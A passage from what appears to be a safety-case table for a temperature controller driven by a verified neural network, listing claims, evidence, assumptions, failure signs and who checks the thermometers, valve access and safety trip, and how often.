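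| Disturbances never exceed 0.6 °C a minute | Recorded runs and physical limits on the feed | No unmeasured source of heat | A larger residual that thermometer error can't explain | Software, every minute; control engineer, after each alarm |
| The network sends 0.3 to 0.5 times the temperature reading | Output of the verification tool | The installed network is the verified one | A command outside the range, or a different file | Software, every minute; independent verifier, after each retraining |
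| The thermometers are accurate to within 0.2 °C | Comparison of three thermometers | They don't share a fault | A disagreement of more than 0.4 °C, or a failed calibration | Software, every minute; technician, twice a year |
| Only the approved controller can move the valve | Network tests and access records | No hidden connection or manual bypass | A valve movement that no approved command explains | Security engineer, every three months and after network changes |
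| The trip acts early enough | Timed heating test and physical limits on the feed | The test covers the fastest possible warming | Faster warming, or cooling that takes over three minutes to start | Process safety engineer, yearly and after equipment changes |
| The trip fails at most 1 time in 100 | Failure records and full tests | It shares no sensor, power supply or valve with the controller | Repeated failed tests, or one fault that disables both | Technicians outside the controller team, yearly |
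| The trip has to act at most once in 11 years | The proof and the operating record | The other claims hold between checks | Two trips in two years, which has about a 1 per cent chance if the claim is true | Plant manager and outside assessor, after every trip |
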